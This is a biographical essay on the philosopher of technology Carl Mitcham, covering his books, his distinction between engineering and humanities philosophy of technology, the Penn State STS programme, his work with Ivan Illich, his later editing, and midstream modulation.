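# Carl Mitcham, philosopher of technology: a professional biography

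## How did Mitcham come to the philosophy of technology, and what did he contribute to it?

Carl Mitcham (born 1941) is an American philosopher who helped make the philosophy of technology an academic field in the United States. His first books were a collection of readings and a bibliography. He also helped found the field's main scholarly society, and in 1994 he published the survey that other philosophers mainly know him for. According to the biography in the Society for Philosophy and Technology's *SPT 2021* (2022), he has written or edited more than 170 publications.

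The philosophy of technology is the study of what technology is, how people know and make it, and what it does to human life. A philosopher in this field might ask what separates a tool from a machine, whether engineers' knowledge differs in kind from physicists', or whether an efficient method is therefore a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* traces the discipline back about a century and a half. For most of that time, writers in the field asked what technology means for society and culture, and the close study of design and artefacts developed only in the late twentieth century.

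American universities taught very little philosophy of technology in the 1960s. Mitcham (1994) notes in *Thinking through Technology* that the phrase "philosophy of technology" made its first significant appearance in English in 1966, in the historians' journal *Technology and Culture*. Philosophers of science were slow to take an interest. Around 1975, Frederick Ferré, a philosopher then teaching a course on technology and values at Purdue University, wrote to the Philosophy of Science Association to ask for more attention to the subject. He learned that his colleagues thought it "not philosophically interesting", as he recalls in *Philosophy and Technology after Twenty Years* (Ferré, 1995). No engineering students took his course in its first semester. After a chemical engineer joined him and they moved the course to the chemical engineering building, only engineers came.

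### Education and the discovery of Ellul

Mitcham comes from Texas. He earned a BA and an MA in philosophy at the University of Colorado and a PhD in philosophy at Fordham University in New York, according to c:o/re, a research centre in Aachen, Germany, where he has been a fellow. The Center for Science and Technology Policy Research's biography *Carl Mitcham* lists his early teaching posts as Berea College and St. Catharine College, both in Kentucky, followed by Polytechnic University in Brooklyn. During the Vietnam War he refused military induction because he objected to that war, though not to war in general.

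As an undergraduate trying to understand the contemporary world, Mitcham was drawn to the idea that modern technology, more than modern science, set the age apart. He recounts in his lecture *La Technique/Technology* (2024) that in 1964 he found *The Technological Society*, by the French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul, in the new acquisitions rack of the San Francisco Public Library. The book argued for this idea at length.

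The translation was new that year, although the French original dated from 1954. Its translator, John Wilkinson, had heard of the book from the novelist Aldous Huxley, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. Ellul's subject was "technique", his word for the totality of rational methods for achieving efficiency in every field of activity. People have always had particular techniques, such as chipping flint or firing pots, but custom and circumstance used to limit each of them. Ellul thought that in modern times people had begun to search deliberately for the most efficient method in everything they did, including schooling, sport, medicine and government, and that the results had joined into a single system in which efficiency and power were the only values. He had read Karl Marx closely, and he believed that technique now held the place in society that capital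 had held in the nineteenth century.

The radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt replied that Ellul's pessimism came from being "brought up mainly on a diet of printed paper". Mitcham continued to face the difficulty behind this jibe. He calls himself deeply influenced by Ellul, but he came to think that Ellul had overlooked engineering. In much of his own work, Mitcham tries to keep the breadth of Ellul's question while learning what engineers do.

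### Building a field by collecting it

Around 1970, writing on the philosophy of technology was hard to find because it was scattered across countries and disciplines. Ernst Kapp had written in German in 1877, and the Russian engineer Peter Engelmeier had published a four-volume survey in Moscow in 1912. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset had published his lectures on the subject in a Buenos Aires newspaper. These writers included engineers, philosophers and sociologists, and no university department had reason to teach them together.

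Mitcham and Robert Mackey put such writings side by side in *Philosophy and Technology* (1972), an anthology of readings on the philosophical problems of technology. A bibliography followed in 1973, first published in *Technology and Culture*. In *Philosophy of Technology* (2006), Paul Durbin, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, calls it a "heroic initial effort". Durbin was not impartial, because he had refereed the bibliography, pressed for its publication and become friends with Mitcham. But both works came out again, the anthology in 1983 and the bibliography in 1985. Mitcham saw both as groundwork for more systematic thinking that he meant to do later.

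The Society for the History of Technology, which publishes the journal, gave Mitcham its Abbot Payson Usher Prize in 1973, according to St. Petersburg Polytechnic University's *Carl Mitcham*, or in 1974, according to c:o/re.

Durbin and Mitcham worked together on the invitation list for a 1975 conference on philosophy and technology at Delaware, and the Society for Philosophy and Technology (SPT) grew out of that meeting shortly afterwards. Mitcham was its first elected president. Durbin thought that Mitcham "deserves more credit than anyone" for bringing philosophers together in an organised way to study technology, which they had until then discussed only sporadically.

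While he taught in Brooklyn, Mitcham was also review and bibliography editor of the annual *Research in Philosophy and Technology*, according to Simon & Schuster, and in 1994 he succeeded Ferré as its general editor. With Jim Grote he edited *Theology and Technology* (1984), a book of essays in Christian analysis. Religion was an important subject in this literature. Ellul had written a theological counterpart to his study of technique, contrasting the human attempt to build a home in this world with the biblical teaching that people are never wholly at home in it. The X-ray engineer Friedrich Dessauer, a devout Catholic, thought of invention as taking part in God's creation. When Mitcham later sorted the field's questions by branch of philosophy, he gave religious questions their own category alongside the ethical, political and metaphysical ones.

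### Two traditions

Mitcham published his systematic book, *Thinking through Technology*, in 1994, while he was teaching at Pennsylvania State University. It has two parts, a history of the field and an analysis of technology itself. The history is based on a contrast between two traditions, which Mitcham explains through grammar. "The criticism of engineers" can mean criticism that engineers make or receive. "Philosophy of technology" can likewise mean a philosophy that belongs to technology or a philosophical study of technology from the outside.

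Mitcham calls the first "engineering philosophy of technology". It starts from engineering and explains the rest of human life in engineering terms. Kapp, whom Mitcham credits with coining the German phrase for "philosophy of technology", was a classical scholar who got into trouble with the German authorities in the late 1840s and spent the next two decades as a farmer and inventor in central Texas. (Mitcham photographed Kapp's house for the book.) Kapp came to see tools as projections of human organs. A bent finger becomes a hook and the hollow of the hand a bowl; the railway extends the circulation of the blood, and the telegraph extends the nerves. Makers need not intend the likeness and often notice it only afterwards. Kapp eventually treated language and the state as projections too, which extended his idea about tools to culture as a whole.

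Dessauer, who had left school at nineteen to found a company that made X-ray machines, went further and asked what happens at the moment of invention. Immanuel Kant had argued that science knows things only as they appear to us, never as they are in themselves. Dessauer thought inventors get past this limit by making contact with a realm of solutions that already exist, one for each technical problem. His evidence was that an invention works even though it was nowhere in the world before. But the fact that a device works shows that it agrees with the laws of nature, and a realm of existing solutions isn't needed to explain that. Mitcham grants that the argument has not survived scrutiny, though he thinks philosophers have been too quick to call it naive.

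Humanities philosophy of technology judges technology from outside, by the standards of ethics, religion, art and politics. Lewis Mumford, an American critic and historian of cities, thought that the mind and its symbols, rather than toolmaking, made us human. He distinguished technics that serve the many needs of life from technics organised for power. His model of the second kind was the "megamachine", a rigid human hierarchy such as an army or the labour gangs that built the pyramids. The megamachine is five thousand years old, so on his account the trouble with technology began long before the steam engine.

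The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that each kind of technology reveals a different side of the world. A windmill passes on the motion of the wind and stops when the wind drops, whereas a coal-fired power station releases energy stored in the earth, transforms it and keeps it ready for use. He thought that people who live by the second kind of technology start to see everything as stock to be used. He objected to that way of seeing, so a cleaner power station would not resolve his objection.

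### Why Mitcham sides with the humanities

Mitcham does not stay neutral between the two. He gives the humanities priority, for three reasons of unequal strength.

One of Mitcham's arguments is historical. Engineers may have used the name "philosophy of technology" first, but in the seventeenth century Francis Bacon had to use philosophy and rhetoric to persuade his contemporaries to put their effort into useful inventions. On this view, the idea of modern technology came from the humanities. Later in the book, however, Mitcham answers an objection from the other side by saying that "historical priority does not entail logical primacy", which applies equally to his own argument.

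He has a better argument from inclusiveness. People make pots in order to cook and cook in order to eat, and, as Aristotle saw, such a chain has to end in something worth having for itself. Engineers can determine which pot is cheaper or stronger, but claiming that cheapness or strength ought to count requires another kind of reason, the kind people argue about in ethics and politics. Mitcham illustrates the point with two books. In *Kinematics of Machinery* (1875), Franz Reuleaux gave mechanical engineering a foundation by reducing machines to forces and motions. Henry Adams, in his autobiography, set machines beside art and religion. A narrative like Adams's could include a chapter of Reuleaux, but not the other way around.

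The last argument is based on the example of Socrates, who went to the craftsmen of Athens in search of wisdom. He found that they knew things he did not, but wrongly supposed that skill in a craft made them wise about everything else. Mitcham considers questioning technical knowledge one of philosophy's oldest duties, and he thinks a philosophy that merely extended the technical outlook would no longer deserve to be called philosophy.

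An engineer could fairly object that the comparison is biased, since philosophy is one of the humanities and the humanities will therefore come out as more philosophical. Mitcham admits that there is "some truth" in this. He answers that an engineer who puts forward a theory about the meaning of technology has stopped engineering and started to philosophise, and must then accept philosophy's standards, including breadth. His answer seems right, but it shows only that questions about ends are not engineering questions, not that people trained in literature or philosophy answer them well. An engineer who thinks hard about ends would do just as well.

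On this last point, Mitcham criticizes his own side harshly. He finds it remarkable how little Ortega, Heidegger and Ellul seem to know about "the real world of engineering". He gives the example of Bernard Dauenhauer, who wrote a study of silence in different kinds of speech. Dauenhauer used Picasso's *Guernica* and T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to describe the language of art, but for the language of technology he relied on generalities from Heidegger and Gabriel Marcel and never quoted an engineer. Mitcham concludes that the humanities can in principle take in the engineer's view but have hardly begun to do so.

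### Four forms of technology

In the second half of the book, he makes a start by sorting technology into four forms: objects, knowledge, activity and volition, by which he means the will or purpose behind making and using things.

A bicycle illustrates all four of Mitcham's aspects of technology. As an object, it is a frame, two wheels, a chain and brakes, and one can ask whether it is a tool or a machine and how it differs from a motorcycle. As knowledge, it includes the rider's ability to balance, which the rider usually cannot explain, the mechanic's rules of thumb about chain tension, and the designer's theory of stresses in metal tubing. Mitcham rejects the common view that technology is just applied science, and one reason to doubt that view is that little of the rider's knowledge comes from physics. Activity covers designing, building, repairing and riding the bicycle. Volition is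 what people want from it, such as a cheap way to get to work, a race win or a profit for the manufacturer.

Durbin (1998), in *Philosophy of Technology in the Americas in the Last Twenty-Five Years*, summarizes how the four forms are connected. Knowledge and volition lead to the activities of making and using, which have to do with objects. The history of the bicycle shows why volition belongs on the list. The early machine was unstable and had a large front wheel that the rider pedalled directly. Mitcham reports that, according to the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, there were many false starts before the bicycle had two equal wheels and a chain, and different social groups saw the machine in different ways. To explain which design won, one would need to know what riders wanted as well as the mechanics.

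Volition also raises the problem of what philosophers call weakness of will, which the other three forms leave out. Someone buys a bicycle to get fit but leaves it in the garage and takes the car, even though the bicycle works and they know how to ride it. Mitcham had already written about weakness of will in connection with computers in 1986. But the chapter on volition is the least developed of the four, as Durbin observes, and Mitcham explains that neither engineers nor philosophers had written much on the subject.

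Durbin derives the scheme from earlier frameworks by Robert McGinn and Stephen Kline, but Mitcham published a first version of these chapters in 1978, in the same volume as McGinn's essay and seven years before Kline's. Durbin also raises a more serious doubt about whether the four forms distinguish technology from modern science. They probably don't, because a particle detector is also an object that people designed with specialised knowledge for a purpose, and physicists spend their days building and running it. The scheme works better as a checklist for remembering skills and motives as well as gadgets than as a definition of technology. Mitcham asked only that a framework be definite enough to guide inquiry and open enough to change.

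### Durbin's objection and the later use of the distinction

In 1998 Durbin reported near-universal agreement that the book was the "benchmark contribution" to North American philosophy of technology. Eight years later he devoted the first chapter of his own history of the field to it, under the title "A Premature Attempt at Discourse Synthesis". Raymond McInnis had argued that a scholarly community becomes a discipline when its members agree on common concepts, methods and goals, which he called a discourse synthesis. Durbin thought that philosophers of technology had reached no such agreement by 1994. Mitcham had tried to supply a synthesis from metaphysics, the study of what there fundamentally is, but the academic discipline did not form around it.

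As a charge of overreaching, this is only half fair. Mitcham offered the book as a "critical introduction" that might serve as a textbook, and he wrote in it that the philosophy of technology was not yet "a well-defined area of analysis", which suggests he did not believe he was announcing a consensus. Ferré read the book as evidence of how fragmented the field was, and hoped that the fragments might turn into a healthy pluralism. But Mitcham did promise more than a survey. He said that the second part would lay a foundation for bridging the two traditions, which is difficult to do while arguing for the primacy of one of them. Durbin remarks that Mitcham's path between engineering and philosophy runs only from engineering to philosophy.

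Some of Durbin's narrower complaints are stronger. He found that the book touched on too many topics too briefly for beginners, and recommended it for advanced seminars instead. It made little use of the detailed histories of particular technologies already in print, so despite its quotations from engineers, it could still look like an outsider's verdict. Mitcham largely accepted this, and in 1995 he edited a volume on how societies shape technologies. Durbin also complained that Mitcham had written "virtually nothing" about the politics of technology. Durbin was a pragmatist who held that philosophers of technology should above all help to solve practical social problems, so a book of metaphysics was bound to disappoint him. But he was right about the gap, because the four forms don't help much in answering who decides which machines get built or who bears the consequences when they fail.

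Later reference works have kept one half of Mitcham's distinction and questioned the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his term "humanities philosophy of technology" for the tradition of Heidegger, Mumford and Ellul, and still recommends his 1994 book as an excellent overview of it. But it doubts the category of "engineering philosophy of technology". Apart from Mario Bunge and Gilbert Simondon, it describes the thinkers Mitcham placed there as isolated figures with little in common and no link to the philosophers who now study engineering practice. The criticism has some merit, since Kapp, the founder of the supposed engineering tradition, was a philologist. However, Mitcham grouped these thinkers because they reasoned outward from technology to everything else, as Kapp and Dessauer both did. That may not be enough to make a tradition, since most of the group had no successors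 who carried on their work.

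## What did he do at Penn State, and how did Ivan Illich influence him?

By the time *Thinking through Technology* appeared, Mitcham was working in a Science, Technology, and Society (STS) programme, a kind of university programme that had not existed when he discovered Ellul in 1964. In this interdisciplinary field, scholars study how science and technology shape society and how society shapes them. Stephen Cutcliffe, in *The Historical Emergence of STS as an Academic Field*, dates its American beginnings to the 1960s and links it to a much older quarrel between the Enlightenment hope of transforming society through science and the Romantic reaction against that hope.

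### The STS programme

Penn State and Cornell opened the first two American STS programmes in 1969, according to *Scripting the Radical Critique of Science and Technology*, a history of the field at the public land-grant universities. Rustum Roy, a materials scientist, founded the Penn State programme, according to the university's *Influential materials scientist Rustum Roy dies*. Roy directed a laboratory that brought together researchers from several sciences to work on hard problems, and his books ranged from science policy to sexual ethics. Universities at the time faced public demands for "values education", which would teach future scientists and engineers to think about the human consequences of their work.

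The colleges of engineering and liberal arts ran the programme jointly, and students in any subject could take its minor. According to Penn State, they studied how research and new technology affect a society's values and institutions, and how human needs influence research. Davis writes in *Board of Trustees Votes to Eliminate STS*, an article on a student news site, that the faculty managed the programme more as a collective than through any single administrator, and that most of their colleagues elsewhere in the university considered this disorganised.

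Mitcham directed the programme in the mid-1990s. According to the course-listing site Coursalytics, he was a professor at Penn State from 1989 to 1999, although the site also lists him at Polytechnic University in Brooklyn until 1990. From 1994 to 2000 he also sat on the American Association for the Advancement of Science's committee on scientific freedom and responsibility.

The programme continued for more than a decade after he left. According to the Penn State Board of Trustees' *Minutes of Meeting* (2011), the trustees voted on 13 May 2011 to close it at the end of June 2012. The university had stopped admitting students to the minor seven weeks before the vote. In the agenda for the meeting, the Penn State Board of Trustees (2011) explained that STS offered no major, that its three minors had fewer than 30 students between them, and that a cost-saving committee had recommended closure.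 Six tenured professors returned to their home departments, and five untenured ones received termination notices. The Faculty Senate Council objected that nobody had properly consulted the programme's staff before those notices went out.

The programme taught about 3,000 credit hours a year, or roughly a thousand enrolments at three credits a course, so it was larger than the figure of 30 students suggests. Many of those enrolled were probably engineers meeting a general education requirement. But the students in these courses belonged to other departments, which made the programme easy to cut.

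### The 1994 summer institute

In July 1994 Mitcham and Leonard Waks, who taught at Temple University and Penn State, directed a summer institute for college teachers called "Rethinking Technology". The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, paid for it. Waks and Mitcham (1995), in *Rethinking Technology*, report that 24 scholars came from the United States, including two from Puerto Rico, and that six more from Argentina, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands found their own funding. Most taught philosophy, but the group also included engineers, historians and teachers of literature.

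Mitcham surveyed the literature, using his distinction between engineering and humanities philosophy of technology, and taught part of the unit on environmental ethics. The group went to Washington to visit the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Several guest lecturers explained how their lives had led them to the subject. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, asked at what points citizens could intervene in the design of a technology. Albert Borgmann, a philosopher from Montana, looked for practices that keep people in touch with reality in a world full of media.

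Waks and Mitcham drew five themes from the discussions. Participants asked what is distinctive about technical action, which applies causal laws to get the greatest desired effect, and what philosophy could contribute to public debate. They asked whether information technology would produce informed citizens or passive consumers, and whether philosophers had any special authority to judge technology, compared with technical workers or indigenous peoples. They also asked whether older habits could survive competition from efficient new ones, for example whether people who own a car can still walk to the shop, even if only the walk is pleasant.

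The directors, Waks and Mitcham, concluded most firmly that philosophy of technology was close to being a normal part of academic life. They based this on the "surprising number" of participants who already taught the subject or were preparing to. This is weak evidence, since people who teach a subject are the most likely to attend a July institute about it.

### The verdict of 1995

Mitcham was less optimistic the following year in *Notes Toward a Philosophy of Meta-Technology* (1995), a fifteen-minute talk for a symposium Durbin organised. He credited the engineering tradition with leading engineers to reflect on their work and to see technology as distinct from science. He said it had also answered the sweeping criticisms of Mumford, Heidegger and Ellul, which philosophers had since replaced with smaller, more practical ones in medical, environmental, engineering and computer ethics. Mitcham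 called this applied ethics "no mean achievement", but also "ultimately marginal", because it left the general direction of modern technology alone.

Mitcham thought the sweeping critics had done no better. Galileo, Bacon and Descartes had helped bring about the modern technological world by criticising the philosophy they inherited. Critics from Rousseau through Marx and Nietzsche to the existentialists had then attacked that world for two centuries with little effect. He compared humanities philosophers to Christians who answer the delay of the Second Coming with "not yet — but soon". Much critical theory reminded him of his favourite television evangelists, who found signs of the end of the world in news of the British monarchy and the Hubble telescope.

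This comparison assumes that Bacon and Descartes had the power that later philosophers lacked. If merchants, craftsmen and armies did as much to create modern technology, Rousseau's successors only failed at something philosophers had never managed by themselves.

The other half of the talk concerned "meta-technology", a term Mitcham took from the philosopher Ernesto Mayz Vallenilla. He divided history into three phases:

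- Before modern times, making things was so bound up with the rest of life that nobody needed a separate philosophy of it.
- Modern societies pulled science, art, the economy and technology apart into independent pursuits, and each acquired its own branch of philosophy.
- Networks were now linking these pursuits together again, most visibly through the World Wide Web, and people were becoming part of a technology they had previously just used.

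If that was right, the philosophy of technology belonged to the second phase and would dissolve into philosophy in general. It hasn't yet. The society that Mitcham helped found was still meeting under its old name in 2021.

He also questioned a standard complaint in the humanities, that technology pushes meaning out of life. The philosopher Lorenzo Simpson had reached this conclusion by distinguishing the value of an action, which lies in its result, from its meaning, which lies in its place in a way of life. Neighbours who spend a week painting a house together get the same result as a helicopter that drops a paint bomb on it, but only the neighbours strengthen a community. Mitcham replied that Simpson had overlooked the delight people take in technology for its own sake. People spent hours on the Web and produced little of use, but he thought those hours had meaning for them.

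### Illich and the limits of tools

Ivan Illich (1926–2002), who lectured at the 1994 institute, was a social critic and former Catholic priest. He grew up in Italy, moved to the United States in the 1950s and later ran a research centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico. The Canadian broadcaster David Cayley recounts in *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him* that the Vatican banned the centre in 1969 and Illich withdrew from Church service. In the 1970s he became famous for books on schools, medicine and technology. Each described what he called counterproductivity, in which people pursue a technique or institution past its proper limit until it defeats its own purpose. Mitcham's association with him went back to the 1970s, according to Michael Sacasas in *Remembering Illich*.

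Illich set out his general theory in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). Mitcham's long study of the book, which has the same title (Mitcham 1991), begins with Illich's example of medicine. Illich estimated that medicine crossed a first threshold around 1913, when a patient began to have a better than even chance of effective treatment from a doctor. It crossed a second in the mid-1950s, when it began to cause disease as well as cure it, through hospital infections, drug-resistant bacteria and complications of surgery. Beyond the second threshold, doctors spend more and more of their effort on problems that medicine has created. Mitcham suggests that this might already account for more than half of all medical effort, but he offers no measurement, which the argument needs. Showing that medicine has passed a limit would require comparing the harm from treatment with the benefits, not just showing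 that harm occurs.

Illich's remedy was conviviality, his word for a society whose tools people can use freely for their own purposes without depending on experts. Anybody can use a convivial tool easily, as often or as seldom as they like, without a certificate and without preventing others from using it. The telephone is an example, but television isn't, because professionals decide what is on and viewers can only watch. Illich wanted citizens to set limits on design and to keep a balance between convivial and non-convivial tools. He did not want to abolish all large machines or centralised production, and Mitcham stresses that he was neither a romantic nor a purist.

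For Mitcham, the book's main insight was that "tools, as material objects, matter", whatever their users intend. He explained why through Illich's contrast between hand tools and power tools. A carpenter both powers and guides a hammer, and can use the same one on shingles, crates or house frames. A nail gun gets its energy from elsewhere, and drywall and shingles require different kinds. A woodcutter feels a blunt axe bounce back and hears a thud instead of a crack, whereas the operator of a big machine has to read gauges. Power tools also give a few people control of large amounts of energy, which creates inequality under any system of ownership.

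Mitcham extended the contrast into a scale. At one end, a person both powers and guides a simple tool. Gangs of labourers, animals, wind or water drive premodern machines, but a person still guides the machines. Steam drives modern machines, and mechanical controls take over part of the guidance. Devices at the far end run on electricity under electronic control.

Mitcham also objected that Illich hid important differences by using the word "tool" for schools and factories as well as drills and brooms. He thought that understanding what makes an institution oppressive requires looking at its size and chain of command, and that the amount of energy it uses explains very little. Illich had also borrowed John Stuart Mill's principle that one person's liberty should end only where it limits another's. Mitcham pointed out that a rule against building harmful tools does not require anyone to build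 convivial ones. He added that communities may sometimes need protection from individual liberty, and that Mill's principle had become a defence of the technological individualism that Illich disliked.

Another of Mitcham's corrections is less convincing. Illich claimed that a tool's conviviality does not depend on how advanced it is, and Mitcham answered that traditional tools are inherently more convivial than modern machines. But Mitcham also suggests that personal computers and kitchen appliances may have given individuals back some of the control that steam-powered industry had taken away, which supports Illich's claim.

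Philosophers had largely ignored *Tools for Conviviality*. Mitcham counted sixteen dissertations in education and one in philosophy among the 25 on Illich up to 1988, and the first philosophical article in English on the book did not appear until 1989. He was disappointed that Winner and Ihde, who wrote about how artefacts affect people, had made no serious use of the book. He was also disappointed in Illich, whose later books moved from the structure of tools towards their effects on how people understand themselves.

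### Illich at Penn State and the "Anti-Design" manifesto

Illich taught at Penn State every autumn through 1996. Cayley describes him as camping on the margins of universities. He refused regular appointments and used what he could earn, "soberly milking that sacred cow", to pay for the kind of scholarship he preferred. Friends came to eat, drink and argue at gatherings he called "living room consultations". One series led to *The Development Dictionary*, a critical guide to the vocabulary of international development.

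In this period Mitcham tried to bring Illich back to social criticism. Illich had become interested in the history of design, and Mitcham recalls in his obituary essay *Ivan Illich* (2003) that he pushed to connect that history with Illich's earlier books. Together they began a piece with the working title "Anti-Design: Notes for a Manifesto on Modern and Postmodern Artifice". In a draft from autumn 1994 they argued that design began with the modern age, contrary to the common belief that all human beings have always designed things. They thought design would probably end with the modern age too, and that people ought to "learn to live without it".

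They planned to argue that designers, especially engineers, cannot deliver the control they promise or contain unintended consequences, and that even if they could, a world planned by experts would be dehumanising. The second argument matters more, because better engineering could weaken the first but not the second. It is also harder to prove, since a well-planned hospital may leave its patients freer than a badly planned one.

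They never finished the manifesto. One modest result was a two-week seminar that Illich and the architect Jean Robert taught in the architecture department in autumn 1995. There the two men imagined a different kind of design that would start from friendship and respect for the world and accept limits.

The draft went further than Illich had gone in 1973, when he still saw a role for large machines, and further than Mitcham went elsewhere. In the meta-technology talk, Mitcham admitted to a "personal attraction" to both the engineering and the humanities traditions. He wanted to contribute to engineering philosophy while keeping "fundamental doubts" about modern technology as a whole. That aim is hard to reconcile with asking people to give up design. Mitcham kept Illich's idea that technology has proper limits, and by 2003 he was describing Illich's work as a case for moderation.

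### The radio conversation and later writings

On 22 March 1996 Mitcham, then visiting the Colorado School of Mines, joined Illich on a radio programme hosted by Jerry Brown, a former governor of California. According to the transcript, KPFA's *Ivan Illich with Jerry Brown* (1996), Mitcham said that Illich's attention to objects, and to how they affect people's experience of themselves and one another, was "the thing in Ivan's work that has been continually most challenging to me". He recalled growing up among rocks, trees and chickens, and thought people now spent more time facing screens than they had once spent facing each other. Even a car windscreen, he said, flattened the world into a picture. Illich said he had found a report in the Penn State library with about 870 contributions on engineering the view through a windscreen.

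Brown suggested that this was a new form of domination. Mitcham replied, "It's not domination. It's transformation." Illich was less ready to drop the word "domination", since he thought people who claim to be equals can still manage and manipulate each other. But his main concern by then was friendship. The Greeks had treated friendship as the finest product of a good political society, while Illich thought that in a technological world any good society would have to start from friendship and hospitality. Mitcham gave Brown's community in Oakland as an example of a place where hospitality came first and politics might follow.

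Mitcham's regret about screens is compatible with what he had recently written about the Web, where he thought people found real meaning. An activity can mean a great deal to someone and still take up the evenings they would have spent with friends. Mitcham did give the pleasure of using technology more credit than Illich usually did.

In 2002 he and Lee Hoinacki, Illich's longtime friend and collaborator, published *The Challenges of Ivan Illich*, a collection of essays on Illich's thought and influence. It also includes a previously unpublished paper by Illich on conspiracy in European history. According to SUNY Press, its publisher, all the contributors had been personally influenced by Illich, so the book is better evidence of what he meant to his friends than of how well his arguments withstand criticism.

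Illich died in Bremen that December. In the obituary essay, Mitcham describes how Illich tried to live by his own idea of limits. He often refused to wear glasses or use a microphone, and for a time he composed his texts by hand before typing them into a word processor. Mitcham compares him with Heidegger, who also studied the past to see the present more clearly. But Mitcham thought Heidegger's history served a "megalomaniac vision" of his own role in renewing the German university, while Illich's encouraged restraint in nearly everything, especially in institutions.

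Mitcham admired Illich but was willing to correct him. In a recorded conversation with Sacasas in June 2020, he shared anecdotes about Illich and discussed the praise of China in *Tools for Conviviality*, which Sacasas summarises as "a bit naive and ill-informed". By then Mitcham had been teaching in China for a semester each year.

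## What did he do at the Colorado School of Mines, and what did he edit?

After Penn State, Mitcham spent the rest of his American career at the Colorado School of Mines in Golden, near Denver. The school is a public research university that concentrates on applied science and engineering, according to its publication *The Road Ahead*. He belonged to its humanities and social science division, Liberal Arts and International Studies (LAIS). According to an author note on the bookseller Hugendubel's site, he taught the ethics of science and technology and contributed to the core courses required in students' first two years.

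A humanities division in an engineering school mostly teaches students majoring in other subjects. In *The True Grand Challenge for Engineering* (2014), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mitcham wrote that engineering degrees commonly leave room for little more than one semester's worth of humanities and social science, spread over eight semesters. Engineering professors, and administrators even more, tended to value these courses only for teaching communication skills. He wrote that his own school hurried students through to become "handmaids of an expanding energy industry".

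### The move and the post

Mitcham was a visitor at Mines by March 1996, when he joined Illich on the radio, but Penn State still employed him. He probably took the permanent post in 1999, the year listed beside his name in Colorado School of Mines' *Emeriti*, a list of retired professors, and as his starting date on the course-listing site Coursalytics. His retirement date is less certain, because Coursalytics lists 2018 but the school's own lists have no retirement dates. That year is plausible, since a Chinese journal still described him as a professor at Mines in September 2016, when it published a translation of his 2014 essay. It is unclear why he left Penn State, though the move took him back to Colorado, where he had earned his first two degrees.

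At Mines he directed the Hennebach Program in the Humanities, which brought visiting professors to campus and supported the humanities there. Ralph Hennebach, a 1941 Mines graduate, had endowed it. According to his Mines profile, Mitcham also co-directed Ethics Across Campus, a programme to bring ethics into the wider curriculum. He was an affiliate of the Center for Science and Technology Policy Research at the University of Colorado in Boulder, where he taught a critical introduction to STS to graduate students in science policy.

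He spent 2003–2004 as a Fulbright professor at the University of the Basque Country in Spain, and later kept a collaborative appointment in its programme on philosophy, science and values, according to OpenMind. He also served on expert study groups for the European Commission in 2009 and 2012, as c:o/re notes. His Mines profile lists science policy and the philosophy of engineering as subjects of his recent work.

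### The encyclopedia and the handbook

Mitcham was editor-in-chief of the four-volume *Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Ethics*, published in 2005. It brought together the separate specialities of applied ethics, a field he had called marginal ten years earlier, in one alphabetical work with entries on the history and politics of science. The encyclopedia continued his work on the anthology and bibliography of the early 1970s, but this time he commissioned new writing from other scholars.

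One of Mitcham's own entries shows how an encyclopedia can make an argument. He wrote the four-page "Humanitarian Science and Technology" with two colleagues, Juan Lucena and Suzanne Moon, although a Mines publications list gives the title as "Humanitarian Science and Engineering". According to *Theory and Practice of Humanitarian Ethics in Graduate Engineering Education*, the three pointed out that humanitarianism grew up in the same period as professional engineering, and that organisations such as the Red Cross were the first to put it into practice. Historians of engineering and historians of charity would not normally need to notice this overlap. For readers of an encyclopedia of ethics and technology, it raises the question of why the two movements had so little to do with each other, which Mitcham later made the subject of a book.

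He edited the second edition, published in 2015, with the philosopher J. Britt Holbrook. They retitled it *Ethics, Science, Technology, and Engineering*, naming engineering separately from technology.

In between, Mitcham worked with Robert Frodeman and Julie Thompson Klein on *The Oxford Handbook of Interdisciplinarity* (2010), a collection of essays on research and teaching that cross the boundaries between academic subjects. Frodeman, a philosopher, directed a centre for the study of interdisciplinarity at the University of North Texas, where Mitcham also held an appointment. The subject was close to Mitcham's own experience, since he had trained as a philosopher but worked in an STS programme and then in a division that combined literature, history and social science.

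### Midstream modulation

In *Thinking through Technology*, Mitcham had argued that questions about the ends of technology belong to the humanities. That left open what engineers who took those questions seriously should do differently at work. In *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006), Erik Fisher, Roop Mahajan and Mitcham proposed an answer for people in research laboratories. Fisher worked on nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University, and Mahajan was a mechanical engineer at the University of Colorado.

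They compared the development of a technology to a stream. Upstream, governments and other funders decide what research to authorise. Midstream, scientists and engineers decide how to carry it out. Downstream, regulators and markets limit what reaches users, who decide whether to adopt it.

Most attempts to control technology had worked either upstream, when decisions about funding were made, or downstream, after harm had happened. Building codes and food and drug laws worked downstream and required only compliance from engineers. The US Office of Technology Assessment worked upstream, forecasting the effects of new technologies to help legislators decide what to fund. Since the 1980s, Denmark had held conferences at which members of the public took part in such decisions.

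Both approaches are badly timed. Before the research starts, nobody knows enough to predict where it will lead, and once a product is in use, it is hard to change. Researchers in midstream are better placed because results are coming in and they are still adjusting their aims.

"Modulation" was the Dutch scholar Arie Rip's word for adjusting a process that is already under way, in place of trying to command it from above. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham described three stages of it. Suppose a team making nanoparticles has to choose a solvent:

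- In de facto modulation, the team picks whatever is cheap and familiar. The choice affects the people who will handle the material and the waste it leaves, whether or not anyone in the laboratory thinks about them.
- In reflexive modulation, the researchers notice that they are making such choices, and see how their work fits into a larger system of funders, firms and users.
- In goal-directed modulation, they adopt an aim, such as avoiding toxic solvents, and judge later decisions by it.

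The second stage is harder than it sounds because engineers learn in their training to make problems manageable by leaving things out. Fisher and colleagues therefore wanted to begin with decisions that researchers were already making, and to show them that reflection could help their work. Otherwise, the researchers would find the exercise tedious and ignore it.

Fisher and Mahajan tried the method in a university laboratory. According to *Nanotechnology and Society*, a summary of the research, they tried only to make researchers aware that they could change their own decisions, not to change those decisions for them. The conversations did not hamper the research, and one researcher altered several decisions as a result. This shows that the method can work with a cooperative researcher, but not that the altered decisions were better for society or that a company with a deadline would tolerate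 the conversations.

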